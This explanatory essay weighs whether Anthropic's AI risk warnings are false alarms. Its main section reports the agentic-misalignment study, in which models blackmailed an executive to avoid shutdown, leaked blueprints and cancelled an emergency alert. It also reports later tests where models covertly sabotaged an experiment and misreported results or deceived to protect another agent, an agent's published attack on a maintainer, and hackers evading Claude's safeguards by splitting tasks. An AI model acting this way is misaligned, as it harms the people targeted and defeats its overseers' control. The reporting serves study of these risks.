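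Much of the older research on hurricanes and floods also found that false alarms had little or no effect. The effect probably depends on how many false alarms people have had and whether anyone explained them. Mackie writes that a single false alarm usually does no lasting harm if the public understands why it happened, but that repeated ones are more damaging. The American town of Carnation has had so many false alarms from its emergency siren that one resident told Nautilus, in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, that she would now wait and try to find out whether the danger was real, though she still expected to feel a rush of panic. Such a short delay might not show up in a survey that asked only whether people had acted.

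If false alarms do some damage, one obvious remedy is to warn less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc's dissertation describes the experiment in full. They analysed the decisions of 354 people, recruited from psychology courses, who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the players decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Most of them had advice from a computer program. The experimenters varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program recommended salt, which changed how often its advice proved unnecessary.

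| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights it advised salt | Unnecessary advice | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 53% | 11 |

Salting costs a fifth as much as the penalty, so it pays whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A player who always followed the program with that threshold would have finished with $15,000, while one who followed the program with the fewest false alarms would have finished with nothing, because that program missed so many freezes. The best program in the game was wrong in almost two-thirds of its recommendations, which is a good reason to consider more than false alarms when judging anyone who gives warnings.

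Trust rose somewhat as false alarms became rarer, and players were less inclined to follow the program that gave the most unnecessary advice. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Players who were told the probability of freezing along with the advice made better decisions, followed the advice more closely and seemed to trust it a little more. The experiment compared only fairly high rates of false alarm, and the players risked only a small cash prize.

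These studies are an imperfect guide to Anthropic because the National Weather Service repeatedly issues the same kind of warning and does not profit from tornadoes, whereas Anthropic has warned about a variety of dangers in products it makes money from. Still, one result from the telephone survey seems likely to apply. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, while the actual false alarm ratio had no clear effect on people's estimates. If the public treats AI companies the same way, people who already distrust Anthropic will remember more false alarms than it has raised, and people who admire it will remember fewer.

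## The blackmail study, Sacks's main example

The blackmail study was Sacks's main evidence for his claim that Anthropic manufactures scares. If Anthropic had rigged one alarming result, people would have good reason to distrust its next one. The company described the study briefly in May 2025 and at length that June.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on tests and risks released with the model, gives a short description of the study. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the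 replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values.

In the next paragraph, Anthropic explained that the scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It said that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. It added that behaviour like the blackmail was difficult to elicit and did not seem to affect the model's ordinary work.

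### The full experiment

*Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's June report, extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Anthropic uses the term for cases where an AI agent intentionally chooses a harmful action nobody asked for.

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that oversees email at a company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without human approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and install a system with a more global outlook. It also learns that Johnson is married and having an affair.

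The researchers then added hints to rule out the alternatives, though they did not tell the model to blackmail anyone. The hints suggested that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who replaced Johnson would agree with him.

The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each model. They also ran versions without the conflict over goals, in which the replacement had the same priorities but was better at the job, to find out what was causing the behaviour. The table shows the blackmail rates for eight of the 16 models.

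| Model | Conflicting goals and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In a separate scenario, an outside company asked for confidential defence blueprints, and every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. A third scenario, which Anthropic called extremely contrived, let the model cause Johnson's death by cancelling an emergency alert. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs.

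Anthropic concluded that existing safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour and advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little supervision. In the summary at the top of the report, it said it had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments. Later in the report, it wrote that the research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

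### The 200 prompts

Once the scenario was finished, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 runs out of 100. The researchers therefore did not ask the same question 200 times and publish the one bad answer, though a listener could take Sacks's podcast remark about more than 200 prompts to mean that. Publishing one bad answer out of 200 would have been close to the hoax he accused them of.

He was more exact on television the same month, saying that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Iterating on a prompt means repeatedly rewriting it. The figure probably comes from Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, who wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" in a thread that the newsletter writer Zvi reproduced in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Lynch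 said that this had not been trivial, and that the team had to make the scenarios more and more detailed.

So Sacks was roughly right about the number, if it counts revisions of the scenario. Anthropic had also disclosed the method. The June report explains that its researchers kept updating the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to behave harmfully.

The team had tuned the scenario only on Claude, but the same prompts produced blackmail in about 80% or more of runs with leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. Lynch was shocked by this. Among hundreds of versions of a scenario, one may elicit blackmail from a particular model because of an odd combination of words, but that effect should disappear when researchers try the same text on a different model. The results from the other companies' models are therefore the best evidence that the researchers had found a weakness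 common to many models, though they don't make Summit Bridge any more like a real company.

The tuning does make the ranking of models unreliable. Anthropic did not look for scenarios in which other companies' models would behave badly and Claude would not, and it acknowledged that they might exist.

Outsiders could check the results because Anthropic had published its code. *From 8B to Frontier*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, used a version of that code to collect about 7,000 responses from 22 models. In an earlier round, a more permissive system prompt had raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%. Whatever its flaws, the study isn't a hoax, but a few sentences of instructions can greatly change the blackmail rate.

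### Whether the models were following instructions

Sacks told Fox Business that the scenario made blackmail "really the only logical result" and that the model was not scheming. He called its behaviour "a form of instruction".

Sacks was replying to Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board. Her claim went further than anything Anthropic had written. She had told viewers that every model "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the blackmail scenario, the fictional company had given the model all the emails, so it didn't have to break into anything. Not every model resorted to blackmail, either.

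Sacks's account is partly right, because instructions strongly affected some models. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed its assigned goal, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's fell from 65% to 1%. But nine of the 16 models still resorted to blackmail in at least a quarter of runs with no assigned goal.

Another test in the report is harder to reconcile with Sacks's view. When the researchers added a direct order not to spread personal affairs or "use them as leverage", Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so it still disobeyed in more than a third of runs. It could always have obeyed by accepting its replacement. In one run, Grok 3 Beta wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was "risky and unethical" and then recommended it.

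Critics found a subtler hint in the system prompt, an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that models still resorted to blackmail without that instruction.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist was much ruder about the study than Sacks was, calling it "deeply, offensively unserious work". Nostalgebraist thought the scenario was absurdly artificial and that Anthropic had never explained what real danger it represented. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic, but answered that the company had trained Claude not to blackmail even in unrealistic situations, so it was worth knowing that the training had failed.

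Nostalgebraist then wrote a better version of the scenario, in which the company was only switching one product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model and the employees behaved professionally. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried to subvert the change in other ways, such as leaking news of the affair to other employees or inventing technical problems. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's own results.

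When nostalgebraist deleted the line about goals from one of the realistic versions, the scheming stopped in all ten runs, but deleting it from Anthropic's original did not stop the blackmail. These are small samples, but they suggest that the original story was extreme enough to provoke blackmail by itself, while in a more ordinary setting a single innocent-looking sentence could determine how the model behaved. Wyatt Walls, a critic quoted by Zvi, worried that many real prompts would be badly thought out. Zvi expected people to routinely tell agents to pursue goals.

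In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation that partly favours Sacks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary conversation, with no examples of a model using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, they argued, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting like the AIs in its training text, often those from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

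According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk responded by asking whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of superintelligent AI, was to blame, and added, "Maybe me too".

If the model was completing a story, "scheming" may be too strong a word for what it did. But an agent with access to an email account sends the message whether or not it is continuing a story, so a real Kyle Johnson would still receive the threat. Some evidence also suggests that the model was not just playing a role. In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those where it concluded that the situation was real. Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

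### Possible and likely

Anthropic described the blackmail study as stress-testing, the approach engineers use when they load a bridge until it fails. The load may be far heavier than any traffic the bridge will carry, so the test reveals a weakness without showing how often bridges collapse. In the blackmail study, one successful run is enough to prove that a model can resort to blackmail without being told to.

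How often this would happen in ordinary use is a separate question. Roughly,

P(blackmail) = P(such a dilemma arises) × P(blackmail, if it does)

The study measured only the last term, how often a model resorts to blackmail once it faces the dilemma. Suppose, to use an invented number, that in one of every 10 million sessions an agent that can send email learns a secret, faces imminent shutdown and has no honest way out. A model that resorts to blackmail in 96% of those cases would do so about once in 10 million sessions, and many months could pass before anyone noticed a case. Some victims would also keep quiet, as blackmail victims often do.

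The runs without a threat or a conflict are closer to ordinary use, but 100 clean runs per model can't establish that blackmail is rare. A model that resorted to blackmail 3% of the time would show no cases in 100 runs about one time in 20. For very low rates, real-world experience is better evidence than laboratory tests, so Sacks's appeal to a quiet year has some force.

Anthropic had written that "we don't expect these scenarios to be common for today's models", and that the exact scenarios would probably never occur, so a year without blackmail is what its forecast implied. Sacks's objection is a good one against anyone who thought the study showed blackmail to be common. Anthropic did expect the risk of something similar to grow as people gave agents more work and more access, so a long period without such incidents, in which agents had that access, would count against its forecast.

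Sacks also argued that open models had since become as capable, but the behaviour was limited by opportunity rather than ability. By June 2025, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 had already resorted to blackmail in 79% of Anthropic's runs. Few agents in use were in a position to do the same. Lynch explained at the time that agents could typically read emails but not send them, needed human approval for their actions, or worked in sealed-off environments.

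OpenClaw, the agent program mentioned on the podcast, weakened those limits by giving models broad permissions to act on their users' behalf. An OpenClaw agent attacked someone two months before Sacks said that no examples had appeared.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set that task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded on 12 February. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

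In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the hit piece as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

At first nobody knew whether a person had ordered the attack. Shambaugh thought this entirely possible, but said it made little difference because the agent had still been willing to carry it out. It matters a great deal for a comparison with the blackmail study, though, because nobody in that experiment asked for blackmail. If someone requested the attack, the agent was a malicious person's tool. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media wrote only of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that humans had really been behind a lot of the apparently impressive AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network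 for such agents.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes part of the operator's statement. The operator called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and gave it very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. In another clause, the operator literally admits to telling the agent what to say, but from the context the word "not" seems to be missing. The operator is a weak witness, being anonymous and having good reason to avoid blame, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

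If the denial is true, the case resembles the experiment in that an agent pursuing an assigned goal used information about a person who stood in its way to put pressure on him, without anyone telling it to. But this agent had no secret to threaten him with and faced no shutdown, and it published its attack openly, which is closer to defamation than to blackmail.

So Sacks's statement that "we actually have not seen any examples of this behavior in the wild" is true if he meant blackmail in the strict sense. If he meant agents acting against people to achieve their goals, which Anthropic's term covers, there was already a probable example. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described the case as a "real-world warning sign".

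### Newer models

Anthropic has largely trained the original behaviour out of Claude, which is another reason a quiet year is hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers achieved the same improvement with a far smaller set of conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

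Anthropic was wary of training models directly on scenarios resembling the test, because this can improve a model's score without correcting its behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

A model may also score low because it recognises the test. The developer Willison quoted a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company was not confident that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

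Other researchers found related behaviour in newer models. In March 2026 a team from two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI agent being shut down. Fortune reported that all seven acted deceptively to protect that agent.

That summer, Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers, including Claude Mythos Preview, in new simulations. In one, an AI laboratory planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the agent running the experiment had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models in that comparison never interfered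 secretly, although many stopped or altered the experiment and told the team.

In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself, but it refused to falsify board meeting minutes.

Sacks's objection to the blackmail study also applies to these results, since the researchers again looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found them. They acknowledged this and warned that a model's low rate might only mean they hadn't tried the version in which it would fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

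## Anthropic's earlier warnings and the charge that they serve its business

Sacks said Anthropic had a habit of frightening people, and the blackmail study is only one example. The table lists four other warnings. The earliest came from OpenAI, two years before Anthropic existed, but three of the seven people who signed it later helped found Anthropic.

| Warning | Condition | Time horizon | Outcome by December 2026 |
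|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: people could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | If OpenAI published the full model | None given | Exaggerated for GPT-2, better founded for later models |
| Anthropic, May 2025: Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction | Without stricter safeguards | None given | Impossible to judge from events, because the safeguards were there from the start |
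| Dario Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | None | One to five years | Open until 2030 |
| Anthropic, November 2025: state-backed hackers had used Claude to run a spying campaign | None | Already happened | Borne out, though largely on Anthropic's own evidence |

### GPT-2

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The full model could continue an opening passage with fairly coherent prose for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced something reasonable about half the time. It sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

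In what Marcus remembers as the "too dangerous to release" post, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The post did not use those words. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to give people more time to discuss the implications.

The first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published was 8% of the size of the full model, and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. Some people were already calling the limited release a publicity stunt. In November 2019 OpenAI published the full model and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, withholding it offered little protection, because a version half its size was already public and its writing was almost as credible. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing,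 the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version scored 6.72. But OpenAI also reported that terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for causes including white supremacy and jihadism.

Anyone could download the full GPT-2 model from November 2019, and the flood of fake news did not follow, so nobody can defend this warning by saying that people heeded it. For GPT-2 itself, the warning was exaggerated, as Palihapitiya said on the podcast. But OpenAI had also written that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable, and since 2024 it has repeatedly reported banning propagandists who were using ChatGPT.

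### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has a written policy that ties the strength of its safeguards to what its models can do. Until May 2025 it released every model under a standard called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next level, ASL-3, requires stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states.

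Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these protections before any model needed them. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under them, though Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Under the company's policy, the stricter standard applies unless Anthropic can show that a model is well short of the danger threshold. Anthropic was therefore saying that it could not rule the danger out, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the danger was there.

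Anthropic did have some evidence for its warnings. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. That article accused the company of too little caution.

The safeguards were in place from the start, so later events can't show whether they were necessary. A controlled trial comparing novices with an unrestricted model to novices with only a search engine would be much more informative.

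The policy also helps to explain a pattern Sacks found suspicious. He said, accurately, that Anthropic tended to release new models alongside studies of the worst they could do. Because Anthropic has to test each model for dangerous abilities before choosing its safeguards, it will have those results by launch day whether or not it wants the publicity, though it still chooses how prominently to announce them.

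### The spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The hackers had got past Claude's training by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers.

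Anthropic published few technical details that other defenders could use to check its account, and some security researchers complained about this. But parts of the report were poor advertising for Claude. It disclosed that spies had fooled the model and that the model had exaggerated its successes to them, sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

This warning is arguably the best supported of the four, because it described an attack that had already happened. In it, Anthropic also predicted that less skilled groups would become able to mount similar attacks. Five months later, the company made much the same prediction about models like Mythos Preview.

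### Jobs

Amodei's forecast about jobs was the most specific of the four. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. That period runs to May 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong. Even then, he could argue that he described only a possibility, though few people would accept that defense if unemployment had stayed near its usual level.

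Sacks thought such fears were overhyped. In August 2025 he gave four reasons for optimism about AI and the economy, as Fortune (2025) reported. One was that the leading models performed at similar levels and kept overtaking each other, so no single model was about to improve itself out of the others' reach. That is a fair reply to people who had predicted that outcome, but a weak one to Amodei, because several competing models would probably make automation cheaper. On *All-In* that year, the speakers also expected AI to remove a lot of jobs, but they thought new companies would create more.

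The record contains one exaggeration, one warning borne out and two unresolved cases. OpenAI made the exaggeration, although Anthropic's founders share responsibility for it. Two resolved cases are far too few to measure how often these people raise false alarms, so the record doesn't prove Anthropic either reliable or unreliable. Whether 20% or 80% of their warnings were false, the chance of finding exactly one false warning among two picked at random would be the same, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

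### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had also signed the GPT-2 post, published an essay arguing against people who played down how disruptive AI could be. He recalled that the shapes he feared in a dark bedroom as a child turned out to be harmless when the light came on, but wrote that with AI, people turn on the light and find real creatures.

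Sacks, then still the White House's AI czar, attacked the essay on X on 14 October, as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* recounts. He accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear. He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, Pietsch reported.

The theory behind the charge is respectable, because rules often cost small companies about as much as large ones. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on safety reports, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend all of it. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that hurts it slightly and its future competitors badly. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* explained the accusation similarly,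 and added sarcastically that Sacks did not seem to mind regulatory capture of his own.

Amodei replied a week later with a statement about what he called inaccurate claims. According to the news site Crypto News Navigator, he stressed how much Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration and wrote that both "want the same thing": for powerful AI to benefit Americans and for the country to keep its lead. He also aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had meanwhile defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

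Amodei's best argument was that SB 53, a Californian AI safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. The exemption removes most of the cost to start-ups, the companies Sacks said he was worried about. A strategy of regulatory capture could still target large rivals, since those that had been less careful would have to spend more to comply than Anthropic, which already followed many of the practices the law required. Sacks was also right that Anthropic had helped preserve the states' ability to regulate AI, because it had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

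All of this is compatible with regulatory capture, but it is also what one would expect from a company that believed AI was dangerous and wanted its competitors to take precautions too.

### Whether danger sells

In April 2026 the accusation shifted from seeking favourable rules to seeking customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the *Core Memory* podcast that Anthropic was using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos. He thought that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear helped them justify it. Like Sacks, he also made a concession, saying that there would be "legitimate safety concerns", as quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

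Altman competes directly with Anthropic and has often warned about AI himself. If alarming statements by the head of an AI company are marketing, his would seem to be marketing too. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and Amodei both signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* gives both examples.

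Marcus, who has no rival model to sell, summed up the routine as "scare, hype, release" and argued that the same people had been repeating it for seven years, since GPT-2. He also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the Mythos announcement, and that the company released Fable just as customers were starting to limit their AI spending.

A sincere company would follow much the same sequence. It would find something worrying, hold the model back, warn people, work on safeguards and eventually release a version it thought was safe. Journalists would write about the warning whether or not the company was sincere. The sequence alone therefore does little to show a company's motives. To judge them, one would have to look at the quality of the safeguards and at what the company did when caution hurt its business.

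Speakers on *All-In* claimed in 2025 that Anthropic's warnings coincided with key moments in its fundraising. This argument has the same weakness, because a company that raises money every six months is never more than three months from a funding round, so almost any warning it gives can be made to look timed to one.

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School, doubted the marketing theory, questioning whether "our product is dangerous and we need to alert the government to that" was such a good pitch to corporate customers. He also said that large organisations were taking Mythos seriously, and that their experts would rather not have another security risk to worry about. *Ethan Mollick Defends Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI Risk Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article from gentic.news, quotes his post.

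A ScheerPost article (2026) answers that point well. It concedes that a carmaker would not boast about how lethal its new pickup truck was. But it argues that AI companies are also selling a story about revolutionary power, and that a modest claim to make life a bit easier "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch".

Mollick's and ScheerPost's arguments concern different buyers. A bank's head of security may well be put off by a supplier that talks about catastrophe, while an investor hears that the supplier has something nobody else can make. Hacking is also an unusual danger because defenders want to pay for the same skill that makes the model frightening. Anthropic was selling Mythos Preview to them from the start, so the warning could plausibly have helped the business, whatever Anthropic intended.

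There is some direct evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it concerns the blackmail study. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the study was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026) posted the quotation in March. The remark supports Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic designs some of its research to make an impression. However, the study was meant to make policymakers notice a risk that the researchers apparently believed in.

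### Sincerity

The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all the theories of a corporate plot and argues that experts with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Others have given up money to warn of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

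Alexander also shows that Amodei's worries predate his business interests. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate.

This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, but weaker support for any particular warning. Most of Alexander's evidence is about human extinction, and a researcher can be terrified of superintelligence without knowing whether Mythos Preview is good at attacking browsers. Alexander also describes the Amodei of the OpenAI years as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. That description clears him of lying,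 but it also makes him sound like someone who would raise false alarms in good faith.

Some critics think Anthropic frightens people too little. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, makes this complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted on LessWrong under the screen name So8res (2026). He objects to Amodei's response in a September interview when Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. A company that wanted as much fear as possible would probably not have passed up that opportunity. It might still prefer fears about hacking to fears about extinction, because the ability to break into computers helps sell a model.

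Ben Thompson's explanation in Stratechery accounts for more of this than the others do. He thinks Anthropic means what it says about safety, and that its sincerity happens to suit its business. He calls the way each new policy turns out to be good for business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". Researchers who want to build extraordinarily powerful machines can join Anthropic and still see themselves as the people who care about the dangers. Thompson considers this a large advantage over OpenAI, which spent years fighting over its purpose and lost many employees to Anthropic.

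He gives examples from the launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it would keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers who had been promised that it would keep none. It cited safety, because the records would help it catch people getting around the safeguards. They would also be extremely valuable for training future models, though Anthropic said it would not use them that way. Anthropic had also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build competing models, again citing safety, but dropped the secrecy after protests.

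Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented its self-interested decisions as good for its users and has often been right. But he finds sincerity more worrying in a company that is trying to build superintelligence, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything. If he is right, the fable is a poor guide to Anthropic, because the boy knew he was lying, while a company whose beliefs and profits favor the same decisions may never find out which of the two motivates them.

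### Other reasons to hold a model back

Anthropic also had commercial reasons unrelated to publicity for restricting Mythos Preview, including a shortage of computing power. Demand for AI has so far exceeded the supply of chips that, as Thompson describes it, suppliers such as Nvidia have captured most of the profits. Mythos Preview was expensive to use, and every chip that ran it was unavailable for Anthropic's other products. A company that cannot serve everyone has to ration access, and limiting it to about 50 important organisations is one way to do so.

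Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for competitors to copy. In *distillation*, a developer trains a cheaper model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, which is difficult without access to the stronger model. Thompson argues that open-weight developers, mainly in China, use distillation to keep turning the leading companies' expensive models into cheap commodities. When Anthropic did release a model of this class to the public, it included measures against both distillation and hacking.

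These are inferences from the state of the market. They don't show what Anthropic's managers discussed in April, and they could all be true alongside a real concern about hacking. But they affect how much credit Anthropic deserves for withholding the model. Gerstner gave it credit on the podcast for passing up a chance to extend its lead, but giving something up is good evidence of sincerity only if it costs something. Withholding the model was expensive if Anthropic could have sold another $1 billion of Mythos Preview that spring. But if all its chips were already busy serving other paying customers, it gave up only the extra profit from switching them to the new model, which might have been small.

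### What a motive can and cannot show

Anthropic benefits in several ways when people believe its warnings, and some of its critics benefit when people don't. Altman sells a competing product, and Sacks has hundreds of investments in companies connected to AI. Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. If it did, Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was dangerous and a rival's statement that it wasn't would both be false, which is impossible.

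Considering a speaker's motives helps readers decide which claims to scrutinize. It is most useful for claims that rest on the speaker's word, such as Anthropic's estimate that its unpublished findings included thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Someone who suspects the company of exaggerating has good reason to discount that number until outsiders can check it. But that suspicion is no reason to doubt the OpenBSD flaw, which the system's own developers patched.

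Self-interest can also affect which true findings a company publicises. A burglar alarm company may quote accurate crime figures without mentioning that burglary is falling. If Anthropic is similarly selective with its research, each study could be sound and the overall impression still too bleak. Sacks's complaint about scare tactics is most convincing in this form. Checking individual studies would not answer it, because one would also need to know about the reassuring results, including any that Anthropic left in the back pages of its system cards or never published.

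## What outside tests showed about Mythos's hacking ability

From April 2026 onwards, government testers, academics and security companies measured how large an advance Mythos Preview was, which Sacks's reasoning from coding to hacking could not show. Their results strongly support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits. The results are much less clear about its ability to find flaws, because older and cheaper models were already good at that.

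A jump in the ability to write exploits helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Defenders can still use exploits to check that a suspected flaw is real.

### Turning flaws into exploits

In Anthropic's test on Mozilla's Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, built two. The targets were 50 kinds of crash that Opus had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five at each kind of crash, according to the blogger Rathod (2026), so it succeeded 72% of the time. Opus's two successes came from several hundred earlier, less controlled attempts, a rate of about 1% at most. The procedures differed, so the comparison is inexact, but that can hardly explain such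 a large gap.

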